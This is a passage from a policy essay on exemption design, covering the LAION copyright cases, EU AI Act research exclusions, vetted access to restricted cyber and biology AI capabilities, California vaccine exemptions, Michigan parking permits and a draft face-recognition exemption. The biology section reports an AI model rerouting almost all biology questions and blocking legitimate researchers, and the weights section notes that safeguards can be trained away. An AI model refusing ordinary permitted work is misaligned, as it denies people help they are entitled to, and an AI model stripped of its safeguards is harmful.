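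Companies soon used LAION's datasets. Google trained its Imagen image generator partly on an earlier LAION dataset. In August 2022, Stability AI, a London company that had provided LAION with computing power, released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B. Stability AI sold access to the generator and raised $101 million from investors that October.

Andy Baio, an American technology writer, called this "data laundering", meaning that a company can pay academics or a non-profit to gather data as research and then use the results in its business. The timing fits his charge, but Article 3 permits less than the charge implies. Anyone who trained on LAION-5B had to download the images again, and a company doing so in the EU would need permission or have to rely on Article 4. The company did benefit from the researchers' sorting and filtering of billions of images,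 which would have been expensive to repeat.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. But it couldn't recall the copies other people already had, and Stable Diffusion had been public for 16 months when the report came out. In LAION's defence, the Stanford researchers could check the dataset only because it was public, and most companies don't let outsiders inspect their training data.

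### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website in 2021. The site's terms prohibited automated downloading.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. LAION had argued that its copy fell under a separate exception for temporary copies. The court disagreed because the download was a deliberate step, separate from the analysis, according to Bristows' *First court decision on text and data mining copyright exceptions*. LAION won instead on the research exception in Article 3. The court doubted that Article 4 applied, since the agency's terms were probably a valid opt-out, but it didn't have to decide.

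The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and relied on both exceptions. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the opt-out failed because the agency had written it in ordinary sentences, and Kneschke hadn't proved that software able to interpret such sentences reliably was widely available in 2021. He pointed out that ChatGPT can read them, but the court held that only technology available at the time of the download counted. The same wording might therefore be a valid opt-out today. Most exemptions in this history widened as technology spread, but this one could narrow as language models get better at reading terms of service.

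The appeal court treated filtering a dataset as applied research in its own right under Article 3, even though companies later used the result. LAION also kept its status despite accepting computing power, taking $5,000 for access to data, and having members who worked for Google and Stability AI, because Kneschke hadn't shown that any company controlled LAION.

Releasing the dataset for free helped LAION in court. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the first court noted that the dataset was freely available and meant to benefit other researchers. If everyone can download a dataset, no company has preferential access to it. But the free release also gave the dataset to companies that couldn't have used Article 3 themselves.

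Neither court approved the training of Stable Diffusion. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) notes that the first ruling covered only dataset preparation. The appeal judges said that Article 4 can extend to training generative AI. In November 2025, however, a Munich court held that Article 4 didn't cover OpenAI's models memorising song lyrics, because the lyrics remained in the model and served no further mining purpose (Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). The Hamburg case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could refer it to the EU's Court of Justice.

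How much the research exception eroded copyright depends on how many images had owners who had validly opted out, because a company could have copied all the others under Article 4. If the owners of 2% of the images in LAION-5B had opted out in a machine-readable way, only a research organisation could lawfully have copied those 117 million images. The true share is unknown. A company using the dataset would also have to check each link for an opt-out, because Article 3 did not require LAION to do so.

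### Research systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Companies can use Article 2(8) for ordinary product development, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

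Suppose a university builds a system that ranks job applicants so that it can study bias in hiring. The system falls outside the Act while researchers use it only for their experiments. If the personnel office starts using it to shortlist real applicants, research is no longer its sole purpose, and the rules for high-risk systems apply. The Act's medical exception for emotion recognition also depends on purpose, but the word "sole" makes the research exclusion harder to extend to other uses.

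A company could build the same system and test it on invented applicants under Article 2(8). Before selling it, the company would have to meet the high-risk requirements, which include documenting the system's design and training data. If the company kept poor records during its research, it might have to repeat some of the work. For a commercial product, then, the exclusion mostly delays the Act's duties.

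Free releases are harder to classify. Under the Act, a free system still counts as placed on the market if a company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A university that posts a model online for other researchers can argue that it has no commercial activity. If a start-up turns that model into a hiring product, the start-up takes on the duties of a provider, but it may know too little about the university's data to fulfil them.

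American state laws treat universities differently. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, has no exception for them. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Several American universities have more revenue than that, but they fall outside the law because none can afford so large a training run.

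The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the new owner had to meet the law's requirements, so a company couldn't have avoided them by buying a model outright from a university. It was less clear whether a company could have avoided them by licensing a model in which the university kept some rights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

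### Admission to restricted models

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold some of their models' abilities from the public, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, but give vetted users access. No statute defines who qualifies. Each company sets both the limit and the eligibility test, and also sells the product.

Cybersecurity has the more developed programmes. A company testing its own server and a criminal planning to break into it can make the same request, and it's hard to tell from the request who sent it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's public models block most cyber work for this reason. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels of access that the company has offered approved users since October 2026.

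| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
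| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID, must describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house team must prove that its company has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and show certified staff, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

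OpenAI's rules in June 2026 were less specific. *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the factors OpenAI weighs. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to the most capable cyber model. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, applicants' answers become part of their contract, so a false answer could put a customer in breach.

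Both companies sell their services to the users they approve. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber*, reports that OpenAI sees security as an important path to more business customers. But a wrong approval could also harm these companies far more than it harmed most of the doctors described earlier. If an approved customer carried out a major attack, the government might restrict the model for everyone. US export controls already interrupted the availability of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and the company needed official permission to restore Mythos, its strongest cyber model, to selected organisations (Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

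### What the companies can see

An AI company can keep monitoring people after it approves them, whereas nobody monitors what happens to pills once a patient leaves the pharmacy. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review the activity that its automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, but only for internal work. OpenAI's programme doesn't include such an exemption by default.

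Neither company can track a finished exploit after it leaves the system. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group in November 2026. Shao reports that researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. An exploit works for anyone who has it until the owner of the target machine installs a fix.

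OpenAI and Anthropic try to control who benefits from each approval. OpenAI's June rules banned approved customers from using their access to serve anyone outside their organisation. Anthropic now lets security firms use their access for client work after a separate approval. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

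### How admission has widened

In May 2025 Anthropic was manually vetting the users it exempted from its safety filters, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher access levels for people who proved more about themselves (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In August it split the programme into a defensive tier, Daybreak Blue, and an offensive tier, Daybreak Red.

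Anthropic first offered Mythos in April 2026, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. By June it was expanding the programme to roughly 200, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The new participants included power, water and healthcare companies. Since October, independent researchers with an ordinary paid subscription have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes a version of Mythos with some of the safeguards still on.

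The number of people with access is much harder to establish. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*), but that was a plan rather than a count. Counting organisations can also mislead, because if 200 organisations each filled all 75 places under Red Team Access, 15,000 people would have it.

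Eligibility has widened quickly, but some conditions have become stricter. The earlier rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* offered a single level of access to people with a legitimate defensive purpose. The current rules also specify how members must secure their accounts, and from 15 December 2026 even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins. These logins would make it harder for an outsider to steal an approved user's access, and such theft is the nearest equivalent here to diversion.

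There is some evidence that wider access does good. Anthropic said in June that its partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The figure is the company's own, and finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone then fixes it. There is less evidence on whether wider access erodes limits. The best test would be the number of approved users each company has removed for misuse and the share of applications it refuses, but there seem to be no public figures for either.

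### Biology

Researchers have fewer ways to get access to restricted biology capabilities in AI models. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and planned use. Approved users get more detailed answers on sensitive topics, but the models still refuse to help with weapons. Institutions request an application through their account representative, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to apply.

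Approval under Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't help biologists either, because it leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it rerouted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* admits that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but says misuse could be catastrophic. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting, which applied even though Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery.

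More caution makes sense in biology, because a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best, while a software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. But the benefits of admitting biologists also take longer to appear. A security team can count the flaws it found last month, while a biologist who gets better answers today may not produce a drug for ten years. This delay makes it easy to underestimate the benefits lost to strict rules.

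### The researchers' complaint

OpenAI concedes that its standard biology safeguards can create "high friction" for people doing useful research. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger Cremieux accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence, and warns that those claims could bring harsh regulation and delay new therapies. His post is polemical, and nobody has measured such a delay. But if AI does speed up drug discovery, blocking most biologists from the best models must slow some of it down.

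Cybersecurity defenders complain that attackers won't wait for them to get approval. Approval can come quickly, though. A security researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon. Red Team applicants may wait longer, since Anthropic says high demand has pushed reviews past its two-week target.

The rules also favour large institutions. A big bank will already have a security certificate, an annual report and a named testing team. Anthropic offers smaller testing firms another route, but they need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Even a talented freelancer can't get Red Team Access. In sport, athletes from richer countries were more likely to hold exemptions, probably because they could get a diagnosis, and paperwork may have a similar effect here.

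The companies have responded to part of this criticism. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* promised priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Subsidies help a small hospital that can't afford the service, but not a researcher who lacks the required credentials.

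Even a government laboratory can be denied access to a restricted model. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards, but Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of testing before releasing Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Researchers whom Anthropic turns away can reapply after seven days, but the company will again decide the case itself, whereas an athlete whose federation refuses an exemption can appeal to an outside body.

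## What has kept exemptions narrow, and what strictness costs

Governments often tighten exemptions but seldom measure the results. Two useful records come from outside drugs and AI. California changed who could excuse a child from school vaccines, and Michigan changed who could park free at a meter. California's rule imposes a duty rather than a ban, but its exemption is structured like the others and also attracts people who want it without qualifying.

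### California's vaccine exemptions

Until 2016, Californian parents could refuse the vaccines required for school by citing personal beliefs. In 2014, 3.3% of the state's kindergartners had an exemption, compared with 2.1% nationwide, according to Axios' *California vaccine exemptions tumble, bucking national trend* (2024). After a measles outbreak centred on Disneyland, legislators passed a law in 2015 that ended the belief exemption starting in the 2016–17 school year. The same law gave doctors broader discretion to grant medical exemptions, according to Infection Control Today's *Change in Medical Exemptions From Immunization After Elimination of Personal Belief Exemptions* (2017).

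The number of children entering kindergarten with a medical exemption then rose from 931 (0.2%) in 2015 to 4,812 (0.9%) in 2018, according to California Health & Human Services. Children can't have become four or five times as likely to react badly to vaccines in three years. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that some doctors gave eczema and food allergies as reasons. Axios' *California kindergarteners have low rate of vaccine-exemptions* (2023) reported that one doctor wrote nearly a third of all medical exemptions in the San Diego Unified School District.

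Even so, most families who lost a belief exemption don't seem to have gotten a medical one instead. The share of kindergartners with every required vaccine rose from 90.4% in 2014–15 to 95.6% in 2016–17, partly because schools admitted fewer children who hadn't finished their shots.

Two laws passed in 2019 tightened the medical exemption. Since 2021, doctors have had to file each new exemption in a state database and follow national medical criteria. They can't charge for filling in the form. The state reviews exemptions when a school's vaccination rate falls below 95%, roughly the level that stops measles from spreading, or when one doctor has written five or more in a year. Parents can appeal to a panel of independent doctors. An exemption lapses when the child reaches the next stage of schooling, such as seventh grade.

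By 2024–25, only 0.1% of California kindergartners had a permanent medical exemption, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025*. A national trend can't explain the fall, because exemptions of all kinds reached 3.6% of kindergartners nationwide that year and 4.2% the next, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026).

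But children in California can still avoid the vaccine requirement without a medical exemption. They don't need vaccines if they are home-schooled or in independent study without classroom lessons, and children with an individualized education program (IEP) keep their services whether or not they are vaccinated. The share of kindergartners who lacked vaccines and were in one of these groups rose from 0.5% in 2016–17 to 3.1% in 2024–25. That increase is about three times the drop in medical exemptions since 2018.

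Some families probably moved from one exemption to another. *Kindergarten Vaccination Status in California after Changes to Medical Exemption Policy* (Delamater, Buttenheim and colleagues, 2023) covers the period after the 2019 laws. Medical exemptions fell, but the share of kindergartners behind on their vaccines rose, according to the Carolina Population Center's *New research looks at kindergarten vaccination rates in California*. However, independent study also expanded during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to vaccines, and *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no associated increase in home-schooling up to 2020.

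County figures suggest that the rule influenced some families' choice of school. In El Dorado County, where 38% of kindergartners attend virtual schools, 95.6% of pupils in classroom schools had all their vaccines, compared with 39.6% in virtual ones. The gap seems too large to be explained by families choosing a virtual school first and then skipping vaccines that nobody required, though some may have done so.

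Moving an unvaccinated child to online lessons still serves part of the rule's purpose, because a child at home can't infect a classroom. By late July 2026 California had confirmed 52 measles cases, while the national count was about to pass the 2025 total of nearly 2,300, according to the California Department of Public Health's *A Healthy School Year Starts with Back-to-School Vaccines* (2026). The state has more than a tenth of the country's people but had about 2% of its cases. However, outbreaks depend so much on chance that one year's figures are weak evidence.

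*School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* reports that after New York ended its religious exemption in 2019, medical exemptions stayed at about 0.2% of public-school pupils. New York had tightened its medical criteria that summer, whereas California had loosened its own. The contrast suggests that the eligibility test matters, although New York's officials also had time to learn from California.

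California's review may now be too strict. In 2015, parents who disliked vaccines could use the belief exemption, so most of the 0.2% of children with medical exemptions probably had a medical reason. If today's rate of 0.1% is accurate, review and paperwork may be keeping about half of such children from getting exemptions. Rounding makes this estimate very rough, and some of the 2015 exemptions might not have met the current criteria. A count of refusals would help, but the state's annual report doesn't include one.

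### Michigan's parking permits

Disabled American drivers can display a placard that lets them use reserved parking spaces. *Parking without Paying* (Manville and Williams, 2015) reports that at least 24 states also let placard holders park free at meters.

In the mid-1990s Michigan separated these benefits. People who meet its general definition of disability still get a placard, but free metered parking requires a special sticker as well. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code*, the applicant must be a licensed driver who can't do at least one of the following:

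- handle coins or tickets, because of poor fine motor control in both hands
- reach a height of 42 inches from the ground
- approach a meter, because of a wheelchair or other device
- walk more than 20 feet, because of a very severe heart, lung, nerve or bone condition

A clinician must certify this unless it is obvious.

Before the change, about 500,000 placards came with free parking. Afterwards only about 10,000 people, or 2% of that number, qualified. The other 98% had not necessarily been cheating, since someone with a weak heart may struggle to cross a car park and still be able to use a meter. The figures show how much narrower the new test is, but there seem to be no counts of how many metered spaces placard holders occupied before and after.

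The reform also left the ordinary placard open to abuse. Harcz (2012), in *implications for blind here should be noted*, shared a Detroit Free Press investigation with a mailing list for blind people in Michigan. The newspaper found that the number of disability licence plates had risen from 93,357 in late 2000 to 249,047 in May 2012, on top of 628,003 placards. One person can have several plates, and the population was ageing, so not all of this growth was abuse. But the state didn't audit the doctors who signed the forms. It also never asked people with permanent disabilities for new medical evidence, so expiry dates on their placards did little to remove anyone who had recovered.

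Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan’s 11.7M license plates have many colors* later reported 305,762 disability plates. In June 2026 a legislator introduced another bill to change the placard rules, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 6025* (2026).

### Removing the reason to cheat

Other cities have better evidence on how disabled parking is used. In 2012 San Francisco convened a committee, mostly of disability rights advocates, to study the problem. The committee reviewed practices in 11 North American cities, according to SFMTA's *Accessible Parking Policy Advisory Committee Recommendations Report* (2014). All the successful programmes reserved more spaces, enforced the rules adequately and charged placard holders at meters. Houston had the toughest enforcement but didn't solve its problem until it adopted the other two measures.

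The committee found no correlation between success and either tighter eligibility criteria or a shorter list of professionals who could certify applicants. This counts against relying on a narrow test alone.

When Philadelphia began charging placard holders to park, the share of vehicles downtown that displayed placards fell from 40% to 2%, and the share of free spaces rose from 2% to 13%. In Portland, Oregon, placard users had occupied 1,000 of the central city's 8,000 metered spaces. That number fell by 70% after the city ended most free parking for them in 2014, according to Streetsblog SF's *Portland makes curbside parking easier by taking away free spots* (2014).

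These comparisons have no control city. A driver who stopped displaying a placard may have been cheating, or may have been a disabled person who could no longer afford to park there.

It is hard to deter placard misuse through enforcement alone. A San Francisco driver could save up to $40 a day with a placard, according to Shoup and Torres-Gil (2016), or up to $10,000 over 250 working days. The fine for misuse was $880, and officers confiscated about 1,800 placards a year. If only one in ten of the city's 67,500 placards were misused, each misuser would have about a 27% chance of getting caught in a year, for an expected fine of about $235. The city would have to raise the fine more than fortyfold to cancel the gain. Charging placard holders at the meter would remove it at once.

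Free parking also gives many people a benefit their disability doesn't require. Manville and Williams argue that a banker on crutches needs a space near the door but doesn't need the city to pay for it. On one Los Angeles street they studied, cars with disability placards accounted for 12% of parking sessions but 80% of metered time. Those cars stayed almost four hours on average, while other cars stayed 32 minutes. Some of the drivers who couldn't park there as a result were presumably disabled too.

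### Five design features

Michigan's rule is based on what a person can't do, which is harder to stretch than a diagnosis. California's state reviewers earn nothing from approving an exemption. When placard holders have to pay for parking, the placard gives them only what they need, which is a space they can reach. California's published counts revealed the growth in independent study. The state's exemptions also expire at set stages.

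No government introduced these features one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The table compares them with the earlier cases.

| Feature | Vaccines and parking | Medicine | Sport | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow functional test | Mixed: Michigan cut free permits sharply, but the 11-city review found no link | Mixed: a height cutoff for growth hormone is easy to check, adult deficiency is not | Unclear: nobody can observe an athlete's "normal health" directly | Missing: many colleges have accepted little more than a doctor's note |
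| Reviewer not paid by the applicant | Supportive: California's medical exemptions fell | Indirect: paid approvals went badly wrong at Done | Supportive: baseball's ADHD exemptions fell from 119 to 54 | Contrary: salaried college staff still approve more students |
| Benefit no larger than the need | Supportive: placard use fell when cities charged | Contrary: doctors still wrote millions of whisky prescriptions under the pint limit | Missing: nobody has measured the effect of WADA's condition | Missing: extra time can overcompensate, but no trial has tested a fix |
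| Published counts | Supportive, but only for spotting a shift | Mixed: Colorado's registry exposed heavy prescribers, with no measured effect | Mixed: baseball omits refusals | Contrary: Stanford's count misled readers |
| Expiry date | Mixed: Michigan renewed placards without new evidence | Contrary: Done automated its refills | Unclear: baseball requires doctor visits, but nobody has isolated the effect | Missing: schools review IEPs yearly, with no measured effect |

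The parking evidence for matching the benefit to the need seems the strongest in the table, because placard use fell soon after cities removed free parking. Functional tests work best when a reviewer can observe the limitation. A reviewer can see that a driver uses a wheelchair, but may not be able to tell whether someone reads slowly because of dyslexia, poor sleep or little practice.

### What carries over to AI

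Companies make pills in counted quantities, and a patient can take each one only once. If five of every 1,000 patients give away their pills, the other 995 prescriptions still go to the people they were written for. A quota can also limit the total, although the stimulant shortage left eligible patients without medication.

A hosted AI model is in some ways easier to control than a pill or a permit, because it runs on a company's own computers. The company can close an account meant for reading menus as soon as it sees in its logs that someone has used the account to identify hundreds of strangers. It can also make access expire automatically, whereas relatives can go on using a dead person's parking placard.

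Downloaded models are much harder to control. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them and may be able to train away its safeguards. A single leak can make the weights available to everyone. If 1,000 approved researchers each have a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta could refuse later applicants, but they could download the model anyway. An expiry date or a count of approved users does little to limit use after a leak like this, so whether to release the weights at all is a far more important decision.

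Software updates can also widen an exemption faster. Adult stimulant use grew over years, which gave researchers time to notice, but an AI company can switch on an assistive feature for every customer overnight. A monthly count would record the change only afterward, so a regulator who wanted to prevent it would need to be told before the update.

Rapid widening can be welcome, though. In 2024 the FDA authorised Apple's hearing-aid software for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. Apple then used a free update to add it to AirPods Pro 2 earbuds that people already owned. Users test their own hearing and don't need a doctor's approval.

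### What strictness costs

A careful review takes time, which matters most to people whose need is sudden or brief. If approval took six weeks, someone who needed help for six months would go without it for nearly a quarter of that time. A 21-day review, which is usual in sport, would end too late to help a student who breaks a wrist a week before an exam.

Reviews also exclude people who qualify but can't prove it in the required way. The US Justice Department accused the Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, of routinely refusing extra time and other help to disabled applicants, including some with lifelong disabilities who had already received accommodations elsewhere. In 2014 the council agreed to pay $7.73 million, mostly to compensate more than 6,000 people. It also agreed to accept past approvals from other standardised exams as sufficient evidence in most cases. This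 change makes help easier to get, but it also carries over any mistakes the earlier reviewers made.

A functional test can exclude people because its drafters pictured only one kind of user. Michigan gives its sticker only to licensed drivers, so a mother driving a child who uses a wheelchair can't get one for the child, even if she would have to leave the child alone to reach a pay station. San Francisco's committee also noted that people with hidden disabilities already face public suspicion that they don't deserve their placards.

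Checking on people after approval reduces their privacy. San Francisco's parking officers don't ask drivers about their disabilities, so they can't tell whether a person obtained a valid placard dishonestly. The committee suggested giving officers access to a photo of the holder, which reveals little about the person's health. An AI company's logs could reveal far more. If a blind person uses an AI assistant to read letters, a full record might include test results, bank statements and messages from a partner.

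Charging people who used to park free also has a drawback, which Shoup and Torres-Gil acknowledge. In San Francisco, half of disabled people had low incomes, compared with a quarter of other residents. But only 16% of disabled people had both a low income and a vehicle in the household, so free parking didn't help many of those with low incomes. The committee wanted the city to spend as much on improving access as it collected from metered disabled spaces.

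Not all disabled people's organisations want looser rules, because abuse takes parking spaces from their members. Michael Harris, who led the Michigan Paralyzed Veterans of America, told the Free Press that parking was his group's biggest issue after health care. Jessie Lorenz, director of an independent living centre in San Francisco, said a neighbour had offered her $400 to use her placard, according to Streetsblog SF's *SFMTA board greenlights push to end free disabled placard parking* (2013).

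These groups tend to want both enforcement and enough help to be useful. Members of San Francisco's committee voted for charges and a four-hour limit, but also for 70% more reserved spaces. Parking proposals published by the Hawaii Department of Health (2025) would make it easier for the public to report expired placards, and would also lengthen free metered parking from 2.5 hours to 4.5.

### When widening does good

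Television captions began as a service for deaf viewers, who at first had to buy a separate decoder to see them. Congress then required most new American televisions sold from July 1993 to have a decoder built in. This put captions in the homes of millions of hearing people, and deaf viewers no longer had to buy special equipment.

Hearing viewers came to use captions to follow speech in noisy rooms, understand unfamiliar accents or learn a language. In 2006 the British regulator Ofcom estimated that 7.5 million people in the UK had used subtitles, and that about 6 million of them had no hearing impairment. A hearing person who turns on captions takes nothing from a deaf person, and no rule reserved captions for deaf people. The share of users outside the original group, about 80% here, is therefore not enough by itself to show misuse.

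Speech recognition followed a similar path, although it also had military and office uses from early on. In 1990 the dictation program DragonDictate cost about $9,000. It could allow people who couldn't type to hold a job. Speech recognition now comes free with ordinary phones, largely because so many people who could type wanted it too.

A tool made for a mass market can still work badly for the people who need it most. Ordinary speech recognition often fails for people whose speech is affected by Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or a stroke. In 2022 the University of Illinois launched the Speech Accessibility Project, with support from several large technology companies, to collect recordings that could help developers fix this.

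Captions and dictation, unlike extra exam time, rarely put other people at a disadvantage. The same is true of an AI tool that reads signs aloud, and restricting it to disabled people would mostly raise its price and mark its users as disabled. Face recognition is different because each new user can identify more people who never agreed to be identified.

### Redrafting an AI exemption

Suppose a legislature bans devices that identify people in public by their faces, "except to assist disabled people". A company could sell such a device to anyone and point to the disabled customers it helps. A tighter version might read:

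1. A company may offer face recognition to a person who can't reliably recognise people they know because of a visual impairment, a brain injury or another lasting condition.
2. A clinician, rehabilitation service or disability organisation must confirm this. It may not take money from the company or charge a fee that depends on its answer. The applicant has access for up to 30 days while waiting and may appeal a refusal to an independent panel.
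3. The device may name only people who have agreed to let that user recognise them. It must immediately delete face data on everyone else.
4. The device must check the user's approval at least once a month. The company may not distribute the feature in a form that works without this check.
5. Every six months the company must publish the number of applications, refusals and active users, without identifying anyone.
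6. An approval lasts four years, and a person with a permanent condition may renew it without new medical evidence. The whole exemption ends after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The functional test would stop a company from selling the feature to salespeople who merely forget names. It could also exclude someone whose difficulty comes and goes, because reviewers may disagree about whether the condition is "lasting".

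Making a reviewer's income independent of the decision would prevent a business like Done. People who have no regular doctor and live far from a disability organisation could still struggle to apply. Temporary access reduces the harm from delay, but it gives a dishonest applicant 30 days of use.

Requiring consent from the people the device names is the most valuable clause because it would keep users from identifying strangers, even if the reviewer approved the wrong user. But it would also prevent a blind employee from using the device to recognise a colleague who refuses, and a user with a brain injury might find it hard to ask everyone. Relatives with dementia may be unable to consent, so the law would need to say who can decide for them.

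The monthly check would let the company withdraw access and would make a copied version less useful, though a skilled programmer might remove the check. People without a reliable internet connection could lose the feature when they need it. The ban on versions without the check would also exclude volunteers who make free, open-source tools for blind people.

Published counts would show a sudden jump in users, or a company that never refuses anyone. They would need some care in small places, where a report of one new user might identify that person.

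The four-year limit would close abandoned accounts without making blind people prove their blindness again every few years. It could cut off people who miss a renewal notice, especially those with memory problems, so the notice should also go to someone they choose. The five-year limit would force legislators to look at the counts. Portland's council similarly required a review of its parking changes after one year, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *City of Portland Disabled Parking*. But if the legislature deadlocked, users could lose a tool they depended on even if nobody had found any abuse.
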